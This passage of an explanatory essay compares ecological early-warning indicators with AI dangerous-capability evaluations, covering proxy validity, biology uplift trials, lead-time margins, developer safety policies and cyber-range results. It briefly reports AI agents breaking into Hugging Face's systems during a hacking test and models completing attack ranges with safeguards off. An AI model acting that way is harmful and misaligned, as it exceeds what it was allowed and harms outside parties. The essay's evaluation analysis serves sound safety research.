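For clean ponds, A is 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.80 and B is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83, so the indicator value is about 67 out of 100. Because the formula multiplies A by B, a species scores well only if both are high. A rare beetle that lived in one clean pond and nowhere else would have an A of 1 but a B of 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17, so its indicator value would be only about 17.

A permutation test shows whether a value of 67 could easily arise by chance. The ecologist keeps the twelve counts, shuffles the labels "clean" and "polluted" among the ponds, and recalculates the indicator value. If mayflies are unaffected by pollution, the real labels should give a value typical of the shuffled ones. There are 924 ways to label six of twelve ponds as clean, and 22 of them, including the real one, give a value of at least 67, so the p-value is 22 ÷ 924, or about 2.4%. An ecologist who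 had not predicted that mayflies would prefer clean water should also count equally strong results for polluted ponds, which doubles the p-value to 4.8%. Larger surveys have too many possible labellings to list, so a computer tries a random sample of them.

The two parts of the formula resemble measures used for alarms. If mayflies are treated as a signal that a pond is clean, B is the detection rate. A is closer to precision, but it gives each group equal weight, as if half of all ponds were clean. Where clean ponds are rare, A therefore overstates the chance that a pond with mayflies is clean.

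### Testing the indicator on new sites

A low p-value doesn't show that the mayfly will work elsewhere. Ecologists often screen many species at once, and among 200 species with no connection to pollution, about ten would pass a 5% test by chance. Choosing the species with the highest indicator value makes the problem worse, because its score probably reflects luck as well as a real link to pollution.

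The remedy is to settle on the species and the rule for reading it, then test both on sites that weren't used to choose them. A rule that classes a pond as clean if mayflies are present, and polluted if they are absent, is right for nine of the original twelve ponds, or 75%. Suppose the ecologist then visits 20 clean and 20 polluted ponds in another district and finds mayflies in 13 of the clean ones and 9 of the polluted ones. The rule is right for 24 of these 40 ponds, or 60%, when a coin toss would get 50%. The 60% figure is the better estimate of how the mayfly will perform in future.

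The choice of new sites matters too. If all the clean ponds in the original survey were in woodland and all the polluted ones were on farms, the mayfly might indicate shade rather than clean water. Surveying more ponds of the same two kinds would repeat the mistake and make it look better supported. The ecologist needs clean ponds on farms and polluted ones in woodland, for the same reason that Kiesecker needed cages that kept out the parasite but not the pesticide.

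### The same premises for an AI probe

The villagers' argument has an AI equivalent, inferred here from ecology. It is that the probe score rose because the model became more capable, and that the same gain brings the target capability closer.

A score can rise without any change in the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether models can exploit a common class of software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of the tasks. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, which is software that supplies tools and organises the model's work. It succeeded on 71% of the tasks at the first attempt and on all of them when allowed several attempts. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that they came from a new, much more capable model. Frog counts can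 mislead in the same way if they rise because surveyors switched from daytime to night-time counts, not because the population grew.

It is harder to check whether a gain on the probe also brings the target closer, because evaluators often can't run the target task. For example, they can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon and count how many succeed. Instead, they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises meant to require the same abilities.

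Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to test such proxies. They study uplift, the increase in what a person can do with a model compared with ordinary tools such as a search engine. They would describe every task by characteristics such as the expertise and equipment it needs, and calculate how similar any two tasks are. A proxy would have to predict performance on other tasks within a set range of similarity before researchers could use it to draw conclusions about dangerous tasks that are less similar.

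As an example of a passing mark, they suggest an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. R² measures how much better a set of predictions is than simply guessing the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

Perfect predictions give a score of 1, and predictions no better than always guessing the average give 0. "Out-of-sample" means researchers calculate the score on cases they did not use to build the prediction, as the ecologist tests the mayfly indicator on new ponds.

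An R² threshold of 0.25 is quite lenient. It leaves 75% of the squared error, so the typical error shrinks by only 13% (√0.75 ≈ 0.87). The appendix to the same paper recommends an even more lenient threshold, a minimum correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the typical error by about 3%. A proxy that barely passed either test might help to rank tasks roughly, but it could not support a decision that a particular model is safe to release.

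Vaccaro and colleagues also give a worked example with assumed numbers. The proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. The two tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which their formula converts to an 88% chance that the proxy would meet the minimum correlation. With the same assumptions, however, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance. These figures are only illustrative, and real ones would have to come from experiments on many pairs of tasks.

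Those experiments would mostly have to use safe tasks, so applying their results to the dangerous task would still be an extrapolation.

Scores that all seem to concern the same danger can also diverge. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 commercial models on hazardous knowledge, resistance to manipulation and how usable their harmful answers were. The correlations between these scores were only 0.33 to 0.56.

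Barnett and Thiergart object to inferring real-world performance from proxy tests. If a model answers 60% of a sample of standard cybersecurity questions correctly, evaluators can expect about 60% on other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from that set. They are particularly concerned that models may do much better outside the test, because the proxy was too narrow or because a real setting allows approaches that the evaluators never considered.

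### What novices achieved with AI help

Biology offers the best evidence on this objection, because researchers have measured both test scores and laboratory results for models of the same generation. By 2025 the scores were alarming. The leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical problem-solving in virology, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with little biological training could use this ability. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.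 The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the same question in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 novices up to 39 four-hour sessions for tasks that model the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. A randomly chosen half could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

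Only 4 of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned before the trial. They estimated, with wide uncertainty, that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Computer | Laboratory |
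| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Estimated effect of AI | 4.16 times the accuracy | 1.42 times the chance of success |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The two ratios measure different things, and both studies have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the 47 people who did coding tasks, while the other ten alternated between working with AI and without it. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had too few successes to show much. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but at the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore compatible with a substantial benefit, though probably not one as large as the computer-based tasks suggested.

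The AI group also showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across the laboratory tasks, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a pattern that a comparison of final results alone would have missed.

In this trial, performance outside the test was worse than the scores implied, the opposite of what Barnett and Thiergart feared. But they were concerned about what a model might do with a capable user, and the trial's participants were mostly untrained students. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The error can probably go in either direction depending on who is using the model, so evaluators can't correct for it by lowering every benchmark score by a fixed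 amount.

### Why the scores and the laboratory disagreed

One explanation is that the tests leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by doing laboratory work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, models with better test scores may give novices little extra help.

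Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a different obstacle when they went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations. In the DNA task, the original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, so most seemed to have failed in the lab work. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

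Choosing the pieces was a purely computational step, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those 27 people with the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If poor advice was a large part of the problem, the link between test scores and laboratory success may be stronger for current models than it was in 2025.

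Other evidence also suggests that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people had assumed. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports larger effects. It found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This is close to the figure of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues, and both figures are for work that people can do at a desk. The target task requires writing a workable procedure, but participants in the laboratory trial also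 had to carry theirs out.

Test designers can try to improve validity by making their tasks more like real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts and images chosen for published papers may hide how ambiguous everyday results are. Using raw data removes one likely source of error, but designers still need to compare the new scores with laboratory results to show that the scores predict anything.

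For that reason, GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running randomised trials about every six months to check the benchmarks. Vaccaro and colleagues would use such trials to fit an equation that predicts uplift from test scores, so that developers could estimate uplift for each new model without another long experiment. Little data is available to fit the equation so far. Four of the nine public evaluations of harmful tasks that they list published no figure for uplift.

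A laboratory trial is also only a proxy for what a real attacker could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Some discount seems right, because the trial gave its novices a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, which an attacker would have to obtain.

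## Lead time: how early a warning must come

A valid test can still warn too late, which makes its usable lead time negative. If a canary collapsed 20 minutes before the miners would have, it could save a party 10 minutes from good air, but not one 30 minutes away.

### Dating the event

To measure lead time, an evaluator needs to date both the alarm and the event it warns of. The alarm is usually easy to date, because the evaluator knows when a score crossed the alarm threshold. The event is harder to date, because nobody sees when a model becomes able to, for example, break into a company network. If an alarm goes off in January and the model fails the full task in March but passes it in May, the capability appeared between March and May, so the lead time was two to four months.

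Evaluators also need to define the event a warning is meant to precede before they look at the results. A warning about cyberattacks could refer to the first successful attack in a simulation, the first real one, or the first to do a certain amount of damage, and these may be many months apart. An evaluator who chooses the event afterwards can nearly always find one that makes the warning look early.

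The lead time in one case is weak evidence of the lead time in the next, so evaluators should report the whole spread. In the earlier example of 200 training runs, an alarm preceded eight of the ten cases in which the capability appeared. Suppose the eight lead times were 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 14 and 21 months, with a mean of 7.5 months. A developer who takes one month to notice an alarm and four to respond might therefore expect 2.5 months to spare.

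In four of the eight cases, however, the alarm came less than five months ahead, and the safeguards would have been late. Two other events had no alarm. A probe with an 80% detection rate would therefore have warned the developer in time for only four of the ten events, or 40%. For the same reason, a report that gives an average lead time, such as the 37 days' warning that dead birds gave of West Nile virus, should also give the spread.

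### Warning signs in a lake

Some alarms go off only after the change has started. Ecologists have examined this problem in their work on regime shifts, which are large, abrupt and long-lasting changes in an ecosystem. In theory, an ecosystem close to such a shift recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A simple model shows what an observer should then see:

tomorrow's deviation = φ × today's deviation + a new random disturbance

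Here φ is the share of any deviation from normal that remains a day later. If the daily disturbances have a variance of σ², the deviations have a variance of σ² ÷ (1 − φ²). When φ is 0.5, this is 1.33σ². When recovery slows and φ rises to 0.9, it is 5.26σ², about four times as much, even though the disturbances are no larger. Each day's value also resembles the previous day's more closely (higher autocorrelation). An ecologist who sees both variance and autocorrelation rise has some reason to suspect that a shift is coming.

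*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes a test of early-warning signals on a whole lake. Over three years, the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, to a lake where small fish had dominated the food web, and monitored an unaltered neighbouring lake. The warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

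The year of warning is counted to the end of the change. The researchers were already adding bass when the signals appeared, so the experiment doesn't show how much notice a manager would have had before the point of no return. It also covers only one event, with one lake for comparison, which is too little to estimate the spread of lead times or a false-alarm rate.

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, asked whether a warning of this kind leaves enough time to prevent the shift. They used a computer model of a lake fishery that could collapse because of angling, which a manager can cut quickly, or building along the shore, which a manager can reverse only gradually.

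How early the manager had to act depended on the cause of the shift. A manager who could cut angling quickly could wait until the shift was under way and still avert it, but one whose only remedy was slow restoration of the shoreline had to act well before the shift. The indicators rose sharply only once the shift had begun, which was often too late. The same signal therefore had a positive usable lead time for cutting angling and a negative one for restoring the shoreline.

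Biggs and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for the critical levels of an indicator at which a manager must act, instead of trying to detect a change in it. They also concluded that policymakers should learn to respond faster, since a shorter response time is as good as an earlier warning.

The ecologists don't discuss AI, but their distinction seems to apply to it. A developer can withdraw a model from sale or pause a training run within days. Securing the model's weights against skilled thieves takes far longer, and persuading thousands of hospitals and power companies to replace vulnerable software takes longer still. A probe might give enough warning to pause training but far too little to secure the weights or replace the software, so whether its warning is early enough depends on the planned response.

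### The margin formula

Developers can't collect a record of lead times for a capability that no model has yet had. They can instead set the alarm a known distance below the target and work out how long progress should take to cover it. Suppose capability doubles every T months, starting from a level C₀:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the alarm goes off m doublings below the target, capability has to grow by a factor of 2^m before the target is reached. That happens when t/T equals m, which gives:

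lead time = m × T

usable lead time = (m × T) − d − r

Here d is the delay between the model passing the alarm level and the next test revealing it, and r is the time needed to respond. Capability might be measured by how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks the model can do. An alarm at 4 hours would then be two doublings below a target of 16 hours.

In the following example the margin is two doublings, the developer tests every two months, and safeguards take five months to install.

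| Doubling time | Lead time | Longest wait for a test | Installing safeguards | Usable lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 2 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2 months | 5 months | −1 month |

When progress is twice as fast, the lead time halves but the developer's delays stay the same, so the safeguards arrive a month after the capability. More frequent tests help only a little, because even continuous testing would leave only one month to spare.

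The formula also gives the smallest margin a developer needs, (d + r) ÷ T doublings. With seven months of delay, that is about 1.2 doublings when capability doubles every six months and 2.3 when it doubles every three. The alarm must therefore go off by the time a model has 45% of the target capability in the slower case and 20% in the faster one. At the lower threshold, many more models that never reach the target will set it off.

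Progress may also speed up after the alarm. If the first doubling takes six months and the second takes three, the lead time is nine months instead of twelve, and the usable part is two months instead of the five the developer expected. Lead times within a single training run can be even shorter.

Better scaffolding can also increase a model's capability without new training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single measurement of a model as a lower bound on what people may later get out of it. Part of any margin has to cover the gap between what evaluators get from a model and what others will get from it after release.

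### Why a fixed margin shrinks

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen, so a margin that seemed ample under an older estimate may now be too short. AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks, in human expert time, that leading models complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubles every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubles every 4.7 months.

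Suppose the target is a network attack that would take an expert 20 hours, and the alarm is set two doublings lower, at 5 hours. The lead time is 16 months under the older estimate and 9.4 months under the newer one. Subtracting the seven months of delay from the example above leaves 9 months of usable lead time under the older estimate and 2.4 months under the newer one.

The newer figure covers the period since late 2024, so progress didn't suddenly speed up between November and February. A developer who relied on the older figure had probably been overestimating the margin for about a year. The newer figure may also be out of date, because AISI reports that recent models have exceeded its earlier trends.

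*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's similar measure for more general tasks, describes a drop in doubling time from about 7 months to about 3.5 for recent models. Two doublings then take 7 months instead of 14, so a 7-month delay uses up all the warning time. METR had noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for that period. A developer who waits for a clear statistical trend before widening the margin may lose much of the warning time.

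Data on pretraining, the first stage of training, suggest a larger change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. A planner using standard scaling laws would have expected a slowdown, and therefore a longer warning. An alarm set far enough above a target loss to give 14 months' warning at the old rate would give two months at the new one.

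This conversion is crude, because nobody knows at what loss a particular dangerous ability appears. The slope also depends on how progress is measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a recent acceleration in four measures and found none in the one based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not been training models for such conditions. A developer who measured progress on that test alone would have seen no reason to widen the margin.

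The formula also assumes that models pass easier tasks first. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from a security company's tests on real software and hardware, which it sorts into four levels:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. The difficulty labels may be poor, or there may be too few challenges at each level to rank the levels. Either way, an alarm on the easy level would not have preceded success on the hard one. Before using such a margin, evaluators would need to order the tasks by how capable models actually are when they start to pass them.

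### Margins in the developers' policies

The three developers' current policies are version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's 2025 framework. None of them now sets the margin as a number in its rules on testing.

| Policy | Margin below the threshold | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 6× in effective compute | Tests every three months |
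| Anthropic, 2026 | No fixed size | Risk reports every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | An alert threshold that should trip before the next full assessment | Assessment before a new frontier model's first outside release, and after large gains |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No fixed size, but a High level comes before the Critical one | Tests before each deployment that might reach a threshold |

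Anthropic originally set its margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were supposed to raise the alarm while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold. Converting that margin to months requires a growth rate, and the current policy uses an illustrative one in which computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a factor of six takes 12 × (log 6 ÷ log 9), or about 9.8 months. If progress doubled in the sense that the policy defines, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the margin would last 4.9 months, so safeguards that took five months to install would be late even if the company noticed the alarm immediately.

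Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. In a review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that margin. It could not predict margins with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

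That was an honest reason to drop the number, but a number is still needed. A developer who declares a model "sufficiently far" from a threshold is still relying on an unstated margin, and outsiders can't check whether that margin leaves enough time to put safeguards in place.

The same revision lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left the teams too little time to improve their methods. A hurried test may miss a capability altogether, but a longer interval reduces lead time. With a margin of two doublings, a doubling time of six months and five months to install safeguards, a six-month interval can leave only one month of usable lead time.

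The current version requires risk reports, which may describe the company's position as it was up to 30 days before publication. It also requires a separate analysis within 30 days after the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These are deadlines for telling the public, and the company may know sooner.

Google DeepMind's rule is the closest to the margin formula. The company sets an alert threshold to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. In 2024, it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with a buffer to cover the gap between rounds. The 2026 version adds that the company may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer inadequate. Either change is the right response to a falling doubling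 time.

The company's alert threshold, though, allows for the time between tests and not the time needed to respond. If the company tested every two months and set the alert exactly two months' progress below the critical level, it would always get an alarm before the capability arrived, but it could still have no time to install safeguards. Under the framework, the company will apply some safeguards before a model reaches the critical level, where appropriate, but it may choose the specific ones only when the model gets there.

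OpenAI relies on staged capability levels for early warning. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks, and one at Critical could create a new kind of threat. For AI that improves AI, the framework explicitly uses High as advance notice of Critical. By the time a model reaches High, the company should have made significant progress on the security it will need at Critical. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

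The framework gives two ways to recognise the Critical level of self-improvement. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that is better at research than any human. The "lagging indicator" is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A company that waited for the lagging indicator would confirm the event months after it began, so its lead time would be negative. Even the leading indicator gives no advance warning, because an agent that meets it has, by definition, already reached the Critical level.

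### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests offer a rare case where the interval between two such levels can be dated. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance.

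If the High rating counts as the alarm and 7 August as the event, the lead time was between five and just over six months. The company found out on 7 August, but the event may have happened earlier, so the true lead time could be somewhat shorter. This is also only one interval, which is weak evidence that the lead time will be the same for the next level or the next company.

The 2025 framework provides a test of whether this lead time was long enough. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the August announcement, still promised to revise the framework. A significant number of Astra tasks were on hold because they did not yet meet the new security standard.

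OpenAI gained some of the time it needed by slowing down. It had already paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also held back its largest planned training run, and restarted a large run on 28 August once new safety requirements were in place. By September it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

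A pause lengthens the doubling time for one developer's own models, which gives a longer warning. It resembles the cut in angling that Biggs and colleagues modelled, because the developer controls the cause and can act on it quickly. But a pause doesn't slow other developers, and the people who defend hospitals and companies against attack can't order one.

### Did the 2026 cyber tests give warning?

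AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for models to attack, come closest to testing AI warnings against real events. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called The Last Ones, in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and Digital Today dates AISI's report on GPT-5.5 to 30 April.

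Attacks by people using AI then increased. On 24 November, as CyberScoop reported, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September. That rise came at least four months after the end of April, which looks like a respectable lead time.

Open-weight models are a plausible explanation for the delay. Companies can restrict access to their best models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months for most of 2025. It called this gap "preparation time" for defenders. The attacks were increasing between August and November, four to seven months after April.

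The match is weaker than it looks, because AISI cautioned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of April 2026. The best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June, equalled models from November 2025 and February 2026, before those jumps. Some of the attackers were also using illicitly resold access to other models, and the same delay may not apply to those.

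It is also doubtful that the attacks depended on the ability the range measures. The range tests whether a model can carry out a long attack alone on a network without active defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre said the attacks it saw were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. People directing weaker models might have done the same. If so, the April result was a warning of something other than these attacks.

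The starting date is also uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) already mentioned "a growing wave of AI-fueled attacks" on 1 September, so the increase must have begun earlier. If it began in the spring, the tests detected a change that was already under way. Better general models might also have caused both the test results and the attacks at about the same time. The Decoder reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, which makes this explanation quite likely.

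No one had said in advance that completing The Last Ones would count as an alarm, or which attacks should follow and by when. Without such a rule, one can later pick whichever milestone fits. One could equally well choose the Hugging Face break-in as the event, but it happened during a test, so the test itself gave no warning of it.

Even if the April results were a true warning, whether they came early enough would depend on how long each defender needed to act. A company that read AISI's report on 30 April and needed two months to fix its worst weaknesses would have finished by July. One that needed six months to replace old systems would have finished at the end of October, when the attacks were already increasing.

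On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed AISI's most difficult range, with the models' safeguards off and no active defenders. This result came too late to warn of the autumn's attacks, but it could still fairly test the method if evaluators write down now what kind of attack they expect to follow, and by what date.

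## False alarms: noise, rare events and the cost of acting

A lower alarm threshold gives earlier warning, but ordinary fluctuations are more likely to set off the alarm. Ecologists faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they disagreed about whether the reported losses of frogs and toads were unusual.

### The census at Rainbow Bay

The main evidence for caution came from Rainbow Bay, a pond on the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. *Scientists Urge Caution in Amphibian Alarm* (Neal, 1992) describes how researchers counted amphibians there. They put an aluminium fence around the pond and sank pairs of buckets along it, 30 feet apart. Animals on their way to breed followed the fence until they fell into a bucket. Every day the researchers emptied the buckets, marked each animal and released it on the other side of the fence.

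Joseph Pechmann and colleagues published the counts for 1979 to 1990. Three of the four species they analysed fluctuated widely and the fourth increased. J. Whitfield Gibbons, one of the team, said they would have reached an entirely different interpretation if they had collected data only during the mid-1980s drought. A two- or three-year survey could have raised a false alarm.

Pechmann and Wilbur (1994), in *Putting declining amphibian populations in perspective*, thought the same might be true elsewhere. They called it "equivocal" whether the declines in protected places exceeded natural fluctuations. They also asked for proper null hypotheses, meaning estimates of how much populations would vary if nothing were wrong.

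Blaustein agreed that most species had too few long records to settle the question, but objected to generalising from one pond. Amphibians are abundant in the south-eastern United States and much of their habitat is continuous, so newcomers can recolonise a pond that loses its frogs. In the western mountains, suitable habitat is more scattered and recovery is less likely. Five of the seven long-term studies that Blaustein reviewed included a declining species.

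Blaustein also argued that conservationists who wait for conclusive evidence may lose whole species. But if they respond to a normal fluctuation, they waste money and political capital, and may lose the credibility they need for later campaigns. Blaustein wanted them to weigh these risks against each other.

Later evidence mostly supports the alarm. In *Amphibian population declines at Savannah River Site are linked to climate*, Daszak, Scott and colleagues analysed 26 years of counts of nine species from the same nuclear site. Four had declined significantly, probably because more years had too little rain and the breeding ponds dried out sooner. The longer study covered more species, so it doesn't contradict the first, but it suggests that even 12 years can be too short to reveal a decline.

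Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues assessed 8,011 amphibian species worldwide in *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (2023). They estimate that 37.9% were under threat in 1980, 39.4% in 2004 and 40.7% in 2022. That rise is modest, but the number of possibly extinct species grew much faster, from 24 to 162 and then 185. Two of the latest confirmed extinctions, of a Central American toad and an Australian frog, followed rapid declines in the 1990s, when ecologists were still arguing about whether amphibian losses were a real problem.

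Pechmann and Wilbur were still right about method, because nobody could tell from a short run of falling counts whether these species were in lasting decline or only going through a drought.

### Warning signs in long records

In theory, variance and autocorrelation rise before an abrupt change, so they should be better alarms than falling counts. Both rose early when researchers added bass to a lake, but they have performed much worse in ordinary monitoring records.

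Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, tested early warning indicators on 126 records of plankton, fish and birds from British lakes and the North Sea. The records covered 39 years on average. The team looked for turning points, where a population switched between rising, falling and holding steady. They counted a warning as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

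For variance, there were 170 cases with a warning, a turning point or both. Correct warnings made up 9% of them, false alarms 53% and missed turning points 38%. In numbers, that is:

| | Turning point | No turning point |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 16 | 90 |
| **No warning** | 64 | Not counted |

The detection rate was therefore 16 of 80, or 20%, and the precision was 16 of 106, or 15%. Autocorrelation did slightly better, at 24% and 21%. The team did not count the quiet periods without a warning, so the 53% is not a false-alarm rate, and nobody can say how often a stable population sets off the alarm.

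Burthe and colleagues also tested whether the timing of warnings matched the turning points more consistently than expected by chance. Only two of the 35 records with turning points passed, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level.

Many of these turning points may have been gentle changes, whereas the theory behind the indicators was developed for abrupt shifts. *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) therefore examined five lakes with well-documented abrupt shifts. It applied four indicators to each of 16 records, and the indicators failed in 44% of the 64 cases.

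At least one of the four indicators gave a warning in 14 of the 16 records, sometimes years ahead. Four coin tosses per record would, on average, produce at least one head in 15 of the 16, though this comparison is rough because the indicators are not as independent as coin tosses. Half of the 64 trends also did not differ significantly from those in simulated data with no shift approaching. Because all five lakes had already shifted, the study couldn't measure how often the indicators give a warning in a lake that doesn't shift.

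O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested warning indicators on series of plankton counts from nine lakes. Of these series, 44 led up to an abrupt shift of the kind the theory describes and 242 did not. Most indicators did no better than chance. On monthly data, one version of a machine-learning model called EWSNet correctly classified 92% of the series that led to a shift, but it gave false alarms on 80% of the others. Another version correctly classified only 12% of the series that led to a shift and 77% of the others.

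Ecologists have since become more cautious about what these signals mean. In their review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) advise treating them as probabilistic evidence that an ecosystem is becoming less resilient, rather than as predictions of imminent collapse.

### Trading misses for false alarms

The two versions of EWSNet seem to differ mainly in how readily they raise the alarm. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates this readiness from how well a test distinguishes dangerous cases from safe ones.

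Most indicators give a number, such as how steeply variance is rising, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from 0% on both rates, when no case reaches the threshold, to 100% on both, when every case does. A useless indicator follows the diagonal, because it goes off equally often in dangerous and safe cases. A better indicator has a curve further above the diagonal. The first version of EWSNet, with 92% detection and 80% false alarms, is only just above the diagonal, and the second is below it.

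Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, drew ROC curves for a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record of a past glaciation. For each, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a sudden change, then ran each model 500 times to get equal numbers of negative and positive cases. They compared rising variance with their own indicator, which measures how much better the second model fits the data than the first.

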